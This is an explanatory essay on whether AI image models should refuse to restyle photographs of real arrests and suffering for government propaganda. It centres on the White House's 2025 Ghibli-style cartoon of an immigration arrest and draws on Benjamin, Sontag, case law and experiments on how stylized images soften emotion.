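# Should image models refuse to restyle real arrests and suffering for official propaganda?

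## The arrest picture that raised the question

An image model is an AI system that makes pictures from written instructions. Most current ones can also restyle a photograph, which means redrawing it as, say, a watercolour, a woodcut or a frame from a children's film while keeping its people and events recognizable. People do this with pets and family snapshots. In March 2025 the White House published a restyled picture of a woman weeping as an immigration officer handcuffed her. The picture drew wide criticism and left the companies that build these models to decide whether a model should decline such a request as a distinct kind of harm, or whether the ordinary rules against harassment, deception and graphic violence already cover whatever is wrong with it.

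### The picture and the replies to it

The woman is Virginia Basora-Gonzalez, a citizen of the Dominican Republic, then 36. Her record comes from a press release by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE, 2025), the US agency that arrests and deports people who are in the country unlawfully. Federal drug agents arrested her in June 2019 and charged her with attempted possession of 40 grams or more of fentanyl with intent to distribute, and with aiding and abetting. She pleaded guilty and in March 2020 received a sentence of twelve months and a day, followed by four years of supervised release. ICE removed her to the Dominican Republic in October 2020. She later came back without authorization, and three federal agencies arrested her in Philadelphia on 12 March 2025. Her case for re-entry after deportation was still pending when ICE published the release.

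On 18 March the White House's X account posted photographs of Basora-Gonzalez weeping in handcuffs. On 25 March OpenAI released image generation inside GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users immediately began restyling photographs to look like the films of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio that made *My Neighbor Totoro* and *Spirited Away*. On 27 March the White House joined in. It quoted its earlier post about her, as Know Your Meme records, and added a cartoon of the arrest. The Daily Beast's *Trump Admin Posts Its Most Unhinged Meme Yet* (2025) describes a stout agent in front of an American flag, putting restraints on a distressed woman.

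Nearly everyone inferred from the cartoon's style and date that ChatGPT had made it. The inference is good but unconfirmed. Neither the White House nor OpenAI immediately answered questions about the cartoon's origin, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT’s viral Studio Ghibli-style images highlight AI copyright concerns*. Some outlets reported the use of ChatGPT as fact without giving a source. OpenAI could probably have settled the matter, since its *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) mentions an internal search tool that helps verify whether a picture came from its model.

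Not all the critics opposed deportation. NDTV (2025) quoted one user who was "on board with strict borders" but found the mockery "embarrassing and shameful". UnHerd (2025) called the account's social media presence dark and juvenile. Karla Ortiz, an artist who is suing other makers of image generators over copyright, was angry on behalf of Ghibli's co-founder, Hayao Miyazaki, whose work she thought the picture had butchered. In *ChatGPT’s Ghibli filter is political now, but it always was*, Robertson of the technology news site The Verge called the picture a jokey public humiliation of what looked like a fairly low-level detainee. Some months later, Roland Meyer, who studies digital culture in Zurich, told NPR for *What's behind the Trump administration's immigration memes?* that the trolling was "an active strategy". He saw such posts as displays of state power that make an aggressive policy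 look normal.

These complaints are about different things. Ortiz's concern about a borrowed style would also apply to a Ghibli-style picture of a cat. Meyer's would apply to many official posts made without AI. Only Robertson's is specifically about what happened to this woman's picture.

White House officials defended the post without apology. Kaelan Dorr, a deputy communications director, wrote on X that it was disappointing to see people more upset about a meme than about the fentanyl crisis, and that hatred of the President had led them to defend someone who "contributed to the murder of Americans by selling fentanyl". Dorr ended the reply with "The arrests will continue. The memes will continue." Alex Pfeiffer, the principal deputy communications director, gave a tighter defence, writing that the picture was a drawing of a convicted fentanyl dealer being arrested and that the administration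 would go on deporting such people, "even the ones that cry". The Daily Beast's *How These White House Aides Twist Hit Memes Into MAGA Trolls* quotes both statements.

Dorr's accusation goes further than the offence ICE listed, which was attempted possession with intent to distribute. The larger problem is that both replies defend the woman's arrest as deserved, which few critics had questioned. Still, they contain an argument that the event was real, the woman had a conviction, and a drawing of a real event does less damage than the drug. The White House stood by that argument. In April its account warned that a deportee's mugshot might end up on a yard sign at the White House, and Philadelphia Magazine reported that Basora-Gonzalez's photograph had appeared on one.

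### How a model restyles a photograph

OpenAI has not published the design of GPT-4o's image generator, but Black Forest Labs, which makes competing models, has described in detail one of its own that does the same job. The model in *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) takes a photograph, *y*, and a written instruction, *c*, such as "redraw this as a frame from an animated film". Its task is to sample a new picture, *x*, from the distribution *p(x | y, c)*, that is, from the pictures that would be plausible given both.

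An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and can reconstruct them, turns the photograph into a sequence of tokens, which are small groups of numbers. The model places these beside the tokens for the new picture, which start as random noise. A fixed offset in the position labels distinguishes the two sets. The model then removes the noise step by step, using the photograph and the instruction each time, and a decoder turns the finished tokens into pixels.

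The network learns this from millions of related pairs of pictures. In training, the researchers blend a picture *x* with noise *ε* in some proportion *t* to get *z* = (1 − *t*)*x* + *tε*, and train the network to predict *ε* − *x*, the direction from the picture to the noise. The network can then start from noise and follow the predicted direction in reverse to produce a picture.

When a model restyles an image, it redraws all of it, even the parts that look untouched. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide*, which covers its current model, advises developers who need part of a picture to stay identical pixel for pixel to paste the edit back into the original. It also recommends saying what should change and listing what must stay, such as a person's identity or the layout of the scene. The person who writes the instruction therefore largely decides what stays the same.

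A restyled picture can keep much of the original's detail. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of GPT-4o Image Generation Capabilities*, gave GPT-4o and two competitors the same landscapes and faces to redraw in styles from Monet to Pixar. GPT-4o reproduced the vivid colours and soft contours of Ghibli films while keeping facial structure, earrings, clothing and hair, which the competitors often lost. The researchers compared a small set of examples by eye, so they give no failure rate, and they also saw GPT-4o shift the lighting or disturb details outside the intended edit. Batifol and colleagues measured likeness by running face-recognition software on pictures before and after an edit and comparing the results. Developers compete on keeping a person recognizable, which is the capability that matters most for a cartoon of a real detainee.

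A model also adds elements that the camera never recorded, though it does not paste in any particular frame from its training data. *Training Data Attribution for Image Generation using Ontology-Aligned Knowledge Graphs* (2025) identifies these additions by describing a photograph and its Ghibli-style version as sets of short statements, then subtracting the photograph's set from the other. It compares what remains with a similar description of frames from Ghibli films. The White House cartoon may contain such additions. One of the photographs shows Basora-Gonzalez already in handcuffs in a parking lot, while the cartoon shows the agent putting the restraints on, with a flag behind him. It is unknown whether the flag came from the instruction, another photograph or the model.

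Automatic style transfer is much older than this episode. Chen and colleagues trace it back to networks that adjusted a photograph's pixels until they matched the statistics of a painting, and then to faster versions that ran in real time. Capturing a particular artist's style still usually took a lot of training data, whereas the new models need only a phrase. They are also quick, because developers have learned to train models to produce in a few steps what used to take 50 to 250 passes through the network. GPT-4o took up to a minute per picture at its launch, and FLUX.1 Kontext took three to five seconds. With Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein]*, released in January 2026, an edit takes under half a second on fast hardware, and the smaller version runs on a gaming graphics card. Anyone may download that model and run it at home, where no company can refuse a request. This limits what a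 refusal by ChatGPT or its competitors could achieve.

### Restyling, altering and inventing

Arguments about official AI pictures tend to conflate three operations. Restyling changes how a real scene looks. Altering changes what a photograph shows but leaves it looking like a photograph. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House posted a picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest that had been edited to show her crying. Inventing depicts something that never happened. NPR's examples include President Trump as Superman and striding through the Colosseum.

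The same model can invent, alter or restyle. Without a photograph, FLUX.1 Kontext invents a scene. With a photograph of an arrest, the prompt "make her cry" asks for an alteration, while a prompt for an animated film frame asks for a restyling. The three differ in how the finished picture relates to a real event, and one picture can belong to more than one category. For example, if no flag hung behind Basora-Gonzalez, the cartoon is a restyling with a little invention in it.

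The difference matters because each operation can do a different wrong. An altered photograph of an arrest may lead people to believe that the woman in it wept when she did not. People who see the Basora-Gonzalez cartoon learn that an immigration officer handcuffed a woman and that she cried, both of which are true. Nobody mistakes a cartoon for a photograph, and the account had attached its own earlier post with the photographs. An invented flag would be a small untruth, and hardly the one that people were angry about.

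A picture can be objectionable even if it misleads nobody, though. Robertson thought the post gross "even if we assume all its information is accurate". Correcting the facts would not answer that complaint, and neither would a "made with AI" label, which only corrects a mistaken belief about where the picture came from. The critics objected to how the post treated a true event. This treatment can be called aestheticizing, which means presenting an event so that viewers attend to its beauty, charm or humour more than to what happened. On this view, the state restrained a woman and then presented her distress to the public as something cute.

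The cartoon may not work that way on everyone who sees it. Robertson also mentions a prominent Silicon Valley conservative who pointed out that most people who see a sobbing anime heroine and a stone-faced agent do not sympathize with the agent. Experiments can test that claim. The complaint about how the government treated the arrested woman does not depend entirely on the results, since mocking someone can wrong them even when the mockery doesn't have the intended effect.

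### What exactly should a model refuse?

A refusal occurs when a model, or the filters around it, declines to produce the requested picture. OpenAI used the word this way in March 2025, when it said it had added a refusal for requests in the style of a living artist. It permitted "broader studio styles", so users could still request the Ghibli style. A harm category is a class of content that a developer's rules name and treat separately, such as harassment or graphic violence. Coercion means force or restraint used on a person: handcuffing, detention, deportation or armed attack.

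Official propaganda here means material, true or false, that a state body publishes to win support for its policies or its use of force. This includes ICE's press release about Basora-Gonzalez, in which an official says that her arrest "demonstrates our commitment to protecting our communities". AI systems therefore need a further reason to refuse a request for official propaganda, unless they should stop helping governments with press releases.

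The question is whether developers should create a separate harm category for requests to restyle a picture of real coercion or suffering, in a way that aestheticizes it, for use as official propaganda. The model would then refuse such requests even when they break no other rule. Alternatively, it could refuse only when a request amounts to harassment, deception or graphic violence under existing rules.

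The Basora-Gonzalez cartoon is a good test because the older rules fit it badly. It contains no gore and is accurate in substance. Rules against harassment come closest, since the post mocks one identifiable person, but her defenders would have to answer the argument that the government was publicizing the arrest of someone with a conviction.

Similar cases that lack one part of the combination show how much each part matters. The Washington Post's *AI generated Ghibli images go viral as OpenAI loosens its rules* (2025) reported that, in the same week, private users made Ghibli versions of the Kennedy assassination and of the 1968 photograph of a South Vietnamese general shooting a captive in the head. Perrigo's *How Those Studio Ghibli Memes Are a Sign of OpenAI’s Trump-Era Shift* adds the murder of George Floyd. Those pictures restyle worse violence than an arrest, but no state body published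 them. A month before the cartoon, the White House had posted real footage of shackled people boarding a plane and presented the rattle of their chains as a soothing sound. That official post mocked the people it showed without restyling them.

Who publishes the picture may be the hardest part to build into a rule. Robertson doubted that OpenAI should or could stop people from merely making such a picture, because if anyone but the White House had posted it, viewers could have read it as a protest against the arrests. A protester and a press officer could upload the same photograph with the same instruction, and the model couldn't tell from those two inputs which of them was asking.

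## Arguments that restyling suffering is a separate wrong

Critics worried about beautiful pictures of political violence long before image models existed. People who object to the White House cartoon now take much of their vocabulary from the German philosopher Walter Benjamin and the American essayist Susan Sontag. Neither wrote about a picture quite like it, and Sontag later doubted part of her own argument.

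### What Benjamin and Sontag argued

Benjamin wrote *The Work of Art in the Age of Its Technological Reproducibility* in exile in Paris in 1935, and a French version appeared in 1936. In its closing pages, he argued that fascist leaders left property ownership unchanged and instead gave the crowds who wanted to change it a way to express themselves, through rallies, parades and newsreels in which they could watch themselves. He called this the aestheticizing of politics and thought it led to war, because only war could occupy so many people and machines without disturbing ownership. His example was the Italian poet Filippo Marinetti, who had praised Italy's war in Ethiopia as beautiful. Benjamin concluded that people had become so estranged from themselves that they could enjoy watching their own destruction.

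Recent writers have taken up the phrase. e-flux's *Populism, or, The Cultural Logic of Late Fascism* applies it to "slopaganda", meaning propaganda made of unwanted AI content. But Benjamin was describing a whole way of governing, and he objected that it gave people spectacle in place of something they were owed. That objection is hard to apply to one cartoon. Someone would have to show that the audience was given the cartoon in place of something they were owed, and a model that receives a photograph and an instruction cannot check this.

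Sontag's "Fascinating Fascism" (1975) is more directly about pictures. It discusses Leni Riefenstahl, who filmed the Nazi party's 1934 rally as *Triumph of the Will*, and whose admirers were by then praising her as an artist who had only ever cared about beauty. Sontag argued that Riefenstahl's work, like fascist art in general, showed control and submission, the endurance of pain, and people turned into things and massed around a leader. She thought admirers coped with this by filtering out the politics and keeping the "aesthetic" merits, a habit that prepared them for "a curiously absentminded acceptance of propaganda".

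Sontag's description of fascist art fits the White House cartoon badly. The cartoon isn't monumental, and its stout agent isn't physically idealized. She also found the same forms in Disney's *Fantasia*, so we can't tell what politics a style serves from the style alone. Her point about filtering fits better. It would apply to someone who scrolls past, notices that the picture is cute and doesn't think about the arrest, though not to the cartoon's loudest fans, who enjoyed it because of its politics.

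Quillette's *The Feminist, the Filmmaker, and the Führer* (2025) objects that Sontag's essay is moralistic and reverses her earlier defence of Riefenstahl. She did reverse herself, but she explained that a taste can be harmless among a few connoisseurs and corrupting once it becomes common. Her lack of evidence about what Riefenstahl's viewers came to believe is a more damaging weakness.

In *Regarding the Pain of Others* (2004), a book about photographs of war and atrocity, Sontag wrote that cameras usually make things look better and that beautifying "tends to bleach out a moral response", while showing something at its worst invites people to act. But she also rejected the rule that photographs of suffering should never be beautiful. Critics had attacked Sebastião Salgado, who photographed migrants in thirty-nine countries, for composing scenes of misery too beautifully. Sontag thought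 the real problem was that he showed powerless people only as powerless and left their names out of the captions. ICE did name Basora-Gonzalez, but being named did not help her.

In *On Photography* (1977), Sontag wrote that photographs create sympathy but also shrivel it, because events seem less real after repeated exposure. In the later book she asked what the evidence for this was and said she was no longer sure. She noted that believers do not tire of images of the Crucifixion, and that Iranian audiences weep at the drama of Imam Hussein's martyrdom partly because they have seen it many times. Where feeling does fade, she now blamed the restless way people watch television and, above all, the sense that nothing can be done. Compassion, she wrote, "needs to be translated into action, or it withers". On that account, a person who can do nothing about deportations may stop caring after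 seeing enough ordinary photographs of them, even if none are restyled as cartoons.

Sontag's essay *Regarding the Torture of Others* (2004) comes closest to the present case. It is about Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers photographed the prisoners they were tormenting. Sontag argued that taking the pictures was itself part of the horror, since the soldiers posed and gloated over people who could not resist. She was even more appalled by the idea that "it was all fun", and quoted the radio host Rush Limbaugh agreeing with a caller who had compared the abuse to a fraternity prank. A lawful arrest is not torture, so that part of her argument does not apply to it. But the argument can still support the idea that people who hold a prisoner do something further to her when they turn her misery into entertainment.

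These texts and the criticism of the cartoon provide material for four arguments that restyling images of coercion does a harm of its own. Each argument needs different evidence, and some of the harms are familiar ones described differently.

### Degrading the person shown

1. A person in custody cannot leave and has little chance to answer back.
2. An agency that turns her distress into a public joke lowers her standing, for no reason that her custody or anyone's safety requires.
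3. The state owes everyone it holds, guilty or not, enough respect to rule that out.
4. So the agency wrongs her, whatever viewers feel or believe afterwards.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron carefully sets out the idea of standing in *Dignity and Defamation* (2010), an article on hate speech law. He defines dignity as a person's basic social status, which includes recognition as an equal and as someone with rights. Publishing something can damage that status without making a false factual claim. Waldron recalls an agitator in the late 1970s who went to prison for covering an English town with posters depicting Black Britons as apes. But the article is about attacks on people as members of a group, whereas the White House mocked one woman and its officials cited her conviction. Waldron's argument applies to her only by extension, or if viewers take her to represent immigrants in general.

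On this view, the harm is to the detainee, and perhaps her family, so confirming it doesn't require an experiment on viewers. The relevant facts are whether people can recognize her, whether anyone asked for her consent, how the post encourages people to respond to her tears, and what happened to her afterwards.

At least one American court has treated public humiliation by the state as an injury. In *Houston v. County of Maricopa* (2024), a man arrested by Phoenix police for assault sued over the county's practice of posting arrestees' photographs, names and birthdates online for about three days. Prosecutors never pursued the charge. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals held that exposure to millions of strangers was the kind of harm his claim required, and that the alleged damage to his reputation added to it.

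This wrong is close to harassment, and a well-drafted harassment rule could cover it. The rule would have to apply to a single post about a single person and recognize that targeting someone in custody makes the harassment worse. It would not have to mention restyling, because people can be degraded without it, as the White House did to the shackled people in its deportation video without drawing anyone.

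### Dulling viewers' sympathy

1. People who see someone suffer tend to sympathize, and public sympathy limits what a government can do.
2. A charming or comic style draws attention to itself and weakens the sympathy.
3. So restyling coercion weakens a limit on government.

If this is right, the people harmed are mainly those whom the government arrests later, once the public has stopped minding. To confirm it, researchers would have to show similar groups either the photograph, a charming version or a plain drawing of the same scene, and compare their sympathy for the detainee and support for the policy. They would need the plain drawing because any drawing might weaken viewers' feelings. Experiments on stylized pictures have tested parts of this. The argument fails if viewers pity the cartoon woman more than the photographed one, as the conservative whom Robertson mentioned would expect.

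The argument also depends on whether viewers ought to sympathize. Sontag recalls Aristotle's view that people owe pity only to those whose misfortune is undeserved. The White House could accept the psychological claims and reply that a fentanyl dealer's tears deserve little pity, so a picture that dulls viewers' pity corrects a mistake. Critics would then have to argue that everyone in handcuffs deserves some sympathy, or that viewers who get used to laughing at such pictures will also laugh at detainees who have done nothing wrong.

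Rules against deception would not cover this harm. *Slopaganda* (Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard, 2025), the paper that coined the word, points out that propagandists can influence decisions without deceiving anyone, by using true information to redirect attention. One of its examples is a news outlet that reports crimes by white citizens as "crime" and crimes by immigrants as "immigrant crime", though each report may be accurate.

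This is not a marginal use of AI. In *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) studied people in India and Taiwan who make such material or try to counter it. They found that deception was neither the main motive for using AI nor its main effect. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, because that lowered their legal and reputational risks.

Rules on graphic violence miss the harm for a different reason. They are meant to protect viewers from shock, but the objection here is that restyled images don't shock viewers enough. Sontag quotes Leonardo da Vinci's instructions for battle paintings, in which he told artists to include the blood, the dust and the clenched fists. She thinks he worried that a picture might not upset people enough. Restyling a bloody photograph in soft colours may even help it get past a violence rule.

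So dulled sympathy, if it happens, is a harm that the older rules don't cover. But dry official prose probably dulls sympathy too, and a rule against everything that makes people care less would forbid much of what any government publishes.

### Making force look normal or fun

1. Officers and supporters take their sense of what is acceptable partly from what their government publishes.
2. An official joke about an arrest presents the arrest as something to enjoy.
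3. People who enjoy force object to it less and may ask for more.
4. So these jokes make later force more likely, or harsher.

People in different government roles would need different things from such a joke. Klincewicz and colleagues, following the philosopher Adam Morton, distinguish those who carry out atrocities, the bureaucrats who authorize them and the ideologues who direct them. Propaganda gives those who carry out atrocities a rationale for what they do. The bureaucrats don't need persuading, only something plausible to cite. A cartoon of a weeping woman offers little rationale, but it can set a mood. The Drift called that mood "chirpy sadism" in an essay on a deportation video set to the song "Closing Time".

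Meyer, the Zurich researcher who called the administration's trolling a strategy, told Nickl in *False Heroes and a Disappearing Soldier* that another reason for its appeal is that AI pictures upset the other side. If Meyer is right, the White House made the post partly to anger critics, and condemning such posts may encourage more of them.

This harm would fall on people who have not yet been arrested. A single post has an effect too small to detect, so researchers would need years of records on complaints against officers, or on public support for harsher treatment, and a way to compare people who saw many such posts with people who saw few. They could also look for arrests that officers staged for the camera. In an extreme example that Sontag describes, the Nazi party planned its 1934 rally partly as a film set. When some footage of party leaders at the rostrum was spoiled, the leaders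 repeated their pledges weeks later in a studio.

The harm done when a government makes fun of its own use of force does seem separate from harassment and deception, because the joke needs no identifiable target and no false belief. It also seems separate from glorifying violence, though that comes closer, since few people would call an ordinary handcuffing violence. But restyling is only one way to make the joke. If every model refused to turn arrests into cartoons, a press office could still set real footage to a cheerful song.

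### Borrowing a gentle style

1. Studio Ghibli's films have led audiences to connect their look with patience and care.
2. A government that publishes an arrest in that look gains some of the goodwill.
3. The government did nothing to earn it.
4. So the style excuses force that viewers would otherwise judge on its merits.

The art historian Sigourney Schultz makes a version of this argument in Design Observer's *Dispirited Away* (2025). Schultz compares the cartoon, in which an officer puts restraints on a weeping woman, with a scene in *Spirited Away* in which a frightened girl, Chihiro, weeps over rice balls that her friend Haku has given her to comfort her. Schultz concludes that the powerful can use AI tools to "rewrite the story of who deserves compassion".

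The comparison could equally support the opposite conclusion. Anyone who knows the film has learned to side with the weeping girl, and may extend that sympathy to the detainee. The picture would then work against the people who posted it.

If viewers' fondness for Ghibli films does carry over to the government, the style misleads their judgment and ties the artists' work to a cause the artists never chose. Researchers could test the effect on viewers by comparing the Ghibli version with an equally charming cartoon in an unfamiliar style. If the associations matter, people who know the films should respond differently to the two pictures, while everyone else should respond to both in much the same way.

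Of the four, borrowed gentleness is the weakest as a separate harm. Part of the complaint is about misuse of an artist's work, and the rest repeats the argument about dulled sympathy. Robertson suggested that OpenAI could have found a willing animator and tuned ChatGPT to that person's style. If it had, and the White House had used the result, the complaint about taking Miyazaki's style would have disappeared, but most critics would have disliked the cartoon just as much. They would still have objected that a soft style makes an arrest look kinder than it was.

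### Changing one feature at a time

Suppose an agency arrests a real woman and photographs her crying. It then has a model redraw the photograph as a gentle, comic cartoon and publishes the cartoon. People who know the woman would recognize her in it. All four arguments, whatever their strength, apply to this case. The table changes one feature of the case at a time.

| Change | Objections it removes | Objections it leaves |
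|---|---|---|
| The woman is fictional | Degradation of a particular person | Dulled sympathy, force as fun, borrowed gentleness |
| She is real but nobody could recognize her | Damage to her reputation, and most ordinary harassment complaints | The agency's use of her distress, and the other three arguments |
| She is calm | Mockery of her tears, and most of the sympathy there was to dull | Public exposure of her arrest, and force made to look normal |
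| The style is sombre | Force as fun, borrowed gentleness | Public exposure of her distress |
| A critic publishes it | The government's endorsement, and with it most of the case about force as fun | Her exposure, and any dulling that the style itself causes |

In June 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security published a picture close to the fictional case. Index on Censorship's *Memes the new frontier of American propaganda* (2025) describes it as an AI image of alligators in ICE caps outside a prison. The picture jokes that alligators surround anyone who escapes from "Alligator Alcatraz", a detention centre in the Florida Everglades where, according to a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union, detainees suffered human rights abuses. The joke is about real detainees, but the picture shows none of them. A rule against making state force fun would therefore block it, while a rule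 that protects identifiable people would allow it.

If the woman wept at her arrest, a cartoon of her standing quietly alters the event as well as restyling it, and misleads viewers about what happened. A strict rule against deception might then forbid the cartoon, though it is arguably kinder to her than an accurate one.

A sombre style removes the joke but doesn't make the picture critical of the arrest. Riefenstahl's propaganda films for the Nazis, for example, were solemn. An agency could publish a grave charcoal drawing with a heroic officer at its centre, and it might glorify the arrest more effectively than a meme would.

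Much of the objection goes away if a critic uses the same cartoon, even though the picture hasn't changed. Similarly, soldiers took the Abu Ghraib photographs to pass around among themselves, but the photographs became evidence against them once the press published them. Sontag thought American leaders would not have admitted they had a problem without the pictures.

An agency's critics can also wrong the person shown when they restyle an image, because that person has no more say over a protester's cartoon than over the agency's. Sontag found that people in besieged Sarajevo wanted photographers to record their suffering but were offended when a sympathetic photographer exhibited pictures of it beside others from Somalia.

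### What defenders can reply

The White House had already published photographs of Basora-Gonzalez weeping, and these may have degraded her more than the drawing did. "In Plato's Cave", the opening essay of Sontag's *On Photography*, argues that people take a photograph as proof that something happened and do not trust a painting in the same way. The photographs also show her actual face to employers and neighbours. These points are a good reply to the claim that the drawing exposed her more, but they do not address the complaint that the White House, after publishing the photographs, added a joke about her tears.

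Defenders can also point out that governments routinely announce arrests, and that the public has good reasons to want them to. The Ninth Circuit judges discussed cases in which publicity served public safety: flyers warning shopkeepers about a suspected shoplifter, a public register of sex offenders, and an FBI press release about a man who had pleaded guilty. Basora-Gonzalez's drug conviction gives the White House a better argument than Maricopa County had.

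But the judges would not accept "transparency" as a reason by itself. They asked what information the county was giving out, to whom, and for what purpose. They noted that the county had published the man's weight but left out the names of the officers who arrested him. ICE's press release does fairly well on those questions, since it sets out the arrested woman's record and the agencies involved. The cartoon does badly because it added no useful information to the release and the photographs. The ruling only let the man's lawsuit go forward, and it concerns punishment before trial, so it does not make the cartoon unlawful. The judges' questions are still a practical way to tell publicity from ridicule.

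Some supporters defended the post as a deterrent, a purpose the county had not offered. Euronews (2025) quoted one who warned people against coming to the country illegally: "Don't be the next cartoon!" Deterrence is an ordinary aim of immigration enforcement, but this warning works only if appearing in the cartoon is bad for the person shown. Anyone who defends the post this way concedes that it hurt her and treats public ridicule as a penalty, though no court imposed it.

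A further reply is that much of the anger at the cartoon was offence rather than harm. Waldron, who supports laws against hate speech, draws the same distinction in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012). Waldron's example is a newspaper cartoon that depicts a religious leader as a terrorist. It may offend believers without being a libellous attack on their dignity, and Waldron would not outlaw it. By the same reasoning, a developer cannot justify refusal on the ground that people found the White House post embarrassing or juvenile.

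American law would not allow even Waldron's narrower restrictions. Leiter's review of the book (2012) notes that regulating hate speech is unconstitutional in the United States, though most other Western democracies do it. The Constitution lets a private company refuse to draw something legal, but the company still needs a harm to justify the refusal. It can cite the detainee's degradation however viewers react, but it can cite dulled sympathy or a growing taste for force only if such pictures change what people feel.

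## Experiments on how stylized pictures change emotion

Researchers were testing how stylization affects people's feelings well before image models could turn an arrest into a cartoon. Film and game makers needed to know whether a filter would weaken the mood of a scene, surgeons wanted pictures that patients could bear to look at, and newsrooms wanted to make violent footage less distressing for the staff who check it. These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether a drawn version of something terrible makes people feel less, though they are not about propaganda.

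### Flatter feelings in both directions

Psychologists often describe an emotion on two scales. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is, and arousal is how strongly it activates a person. Anger and depression are both unpleasant, but anger is high in arousal and depression is low.

In *Emotional response and visual attention to non-photorealistic images*, Mould, Mandryk and Li (2012) used these scales to compare photographs with stylized copies. They took 18 photographs from the International Affective Picture System, a research collection with emotional ratings from earlier studies. The photographs covered every combination of low, neutral and high valence and arousal, and included a tiger, a gun, a beach and a cemetery. Software turned each photograph into a line drawing, a picture made of dots, two kinds of painting, and a "photo abstraction" that simplified the image but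 kept its edges and colour gradients. The researchers also made two blurred versions for comparison.

Forty-two people aged 18 to 33 rated all of these on nine-point scales. Stylization generally moved their feelings towards neutral. The painting filters did this most, making unpleasant photographs less unpleasant and pleasant ones less pleasant. Style made more difference when the original photograph was more arousing, and it did not significantly change arousal for calm photographs. The photo abstraction stayed closest to the originals, and no style removed the feeling altogether.

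If this carries over to arrests, a painted version would be less upsetting to distressed viewers and also less enjoyable to those who enjoyed the photograph. The experiment therefore does not support the worry that restyling makes force more fun. However, these filters were not designed to be funny or cute. Mould and colleagues expected one painting filter, which strengthened the colours, to make neutral photographs seem more cheerful, but they detected no such effect. A Ghibli-style cartoon changes much more than colour, and its charm could add a pleasant feeling that the old filters could not.

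Stylization also softens pictures that people find much harder to look at. Besançon, Semmo and colleagues tested photographs of surgery in *Reducing Affective Responses to Surgical Images through Color Manipulation and Stylization* (2018), and published a longer account, with videos and further interviews, as *Reducing Affective Responses to Surgical Images and Videos through Stylization* (2020). Thirty volunteers looked at five surgical photographs and five neutral ones, unfiltered and through six filters, for two seconds at a time. After each picture, they rated from 1 to 9 how difficult it had been to look at.

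The unfiltered surgical photographs averaged about 5. All six filters made them moderately easier to look at. Turning the picture grey helped least, shifting the red of blood towards blue or purple probably helped a little more, and the four filters that smoothed the picture helped most. The researchers were surprised that recolouring helped less than smoothing, because video games and Japanese animation often recolour blood to make violence acceptable. One of the smoothing filters also strengthened outlines, and eight volunteers said the result looked like a cartoon or comic strip. Eight said it made surgery easier to look at, though one found the bold outlines harder to take.

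Both experiments showed every participant the same photographs in different styles. This makes small differences easier to detect, but it also lets participants guess what the researchers hope to find. Besançon and colleagues acknowledge that some may have adjusted their answers to match. Someone who scrolls past a single cartoon has no other version to compare it with, and may react differently.

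### How much comes from lost detail?

The simplest explanation is that stylized pictures stir less emotion because they are harder to make out. If that were the only reason, we could infer little from the results about current image models, which can keep a person's face, clothing and posture.

Mould and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that difficulty recognizing the scene doesn't fully explain the weaker reactions to stylized pictures. Half of their participants saw the original photographs first and so knew what each stylized picture showed. If recognition were the only problem, this group should have reacted more strongly to the stylized versions than the group that saw the originals last, but it did not. Reactions to the stylized pictures also did not consistently follow reactions to the blurred ones, which lose detail without gaining a style.

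Neither reason is decisive. The order test compares two groups of about 21 people, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. The blur test is least convincing for unpleasant and highly arousing photographs, which matter most here. Among unpleasant photographs, the painted versions were rated less unpleasant than the other styles but did not differ significantly from the blurred ones. Among highly arousing photographs, one of the painting filters and the overall blur gave similar results.

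In eye-tracking data from the first 14 participants, people viewing a photograph of crying children looked mostly at four of the faces and a pair of outstretched hands. In one of the painted versions, they no longer looked at the hands or at two of the faces, including the one the researchers considered the most expressive. The remaining faces were still recognizable as faces but had lost their expressions. This photograph is the closest any of these experiments comes to a picture of a weeping detainee, but the filter removed the weeping, while the White House cartoon kept it.

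The surgical experiment also suggests that lost detail matters. Filters that made surgery easier to look at also tended to make it harder to recognize, according to volunteers' ratings, and no filter clearly avoided this trade-off. Besançon and colleagues had already excluded the least suitable filters by asking four surgeons, who later became co-authors, to sort 13 versions of their own photographs by how useful each would be for explaining an operation. The surgeons rejected most of the artistic styles, such as watercolour, hatching and dots, because they removed too much information.

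For the later paper, three surgeons adjusted the filters to the strongest setting that still kept the important information. Their typical choices were close to the settings that had made surgery easier for the volunteers to look at, so a picture can be less repellent and still keep what an expert needs.

The effect of a current image model is hard to predict from these results. Of the 2012 styles, the photo abstraction preserved the most detail and changed people's feelings least, so a model that preserves a detainee's face and tears may dull viewers' feelings less than the old filters did. But a model can also redraw the face to be rounder and sweeter, which those filters could not do.

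### Putting a number on the softening

The largest of these experiments, reported by Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2023) in *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery Using AI Filters*, had 107 participants, mostly journalists and human rights investigators. More than half came across potentially disturbing material at least several times a week. The researchers used a neural network that gives one picture the visual style of another, producing a greyscale drawing, a lightly coloured drawing and a Renaissance-style painting. They compared these with blurring the whole picture and blurring only the disturbing area.

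Participants rated seven negative feelings, including distress and fear, from 1 to 5 for each filtered picture and for its original. With the painting filter, the average fell from 2.322 to 1.439. Sarridis and colleagues express that as a share of the original rating:

(2.322 − 1.439) / 2.322 = 0.883 / 2.322 = 38.03%

The drawing filter lowered the average from 2.156 to 1.501, a drop of 30.38%. The painting filter produced a larger drop, but the two are hard to compare because each filter was applied to a different photograph. The painted photograph upset people more to begin with, which left more room for improvement, and its content may have suited the filter.

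The percentage falls are also hard to compare because the lowest possible rating is 1, so the largest possible fall depends on the starting average. The photograph for the coloured drawing started at only 1.603. Even if the filter had removed all negative feeling, the average would have fallen to 1, a drop of 37.6%, which is less than the painting filter's 38.03%.

| Filter | Negative feeling, original to filtered | Reported fall | Largest fall the scale allows | Participants who could say what was shown | How disturbing, on four shared photographs |
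|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 2.322 to 1.439 | 38.03% | 56.9% | 81.31% | 2.692 |
| Drawing | 2.156 to 1.501 | 30.38% | 53.6% | 97.19% | 1.977 |
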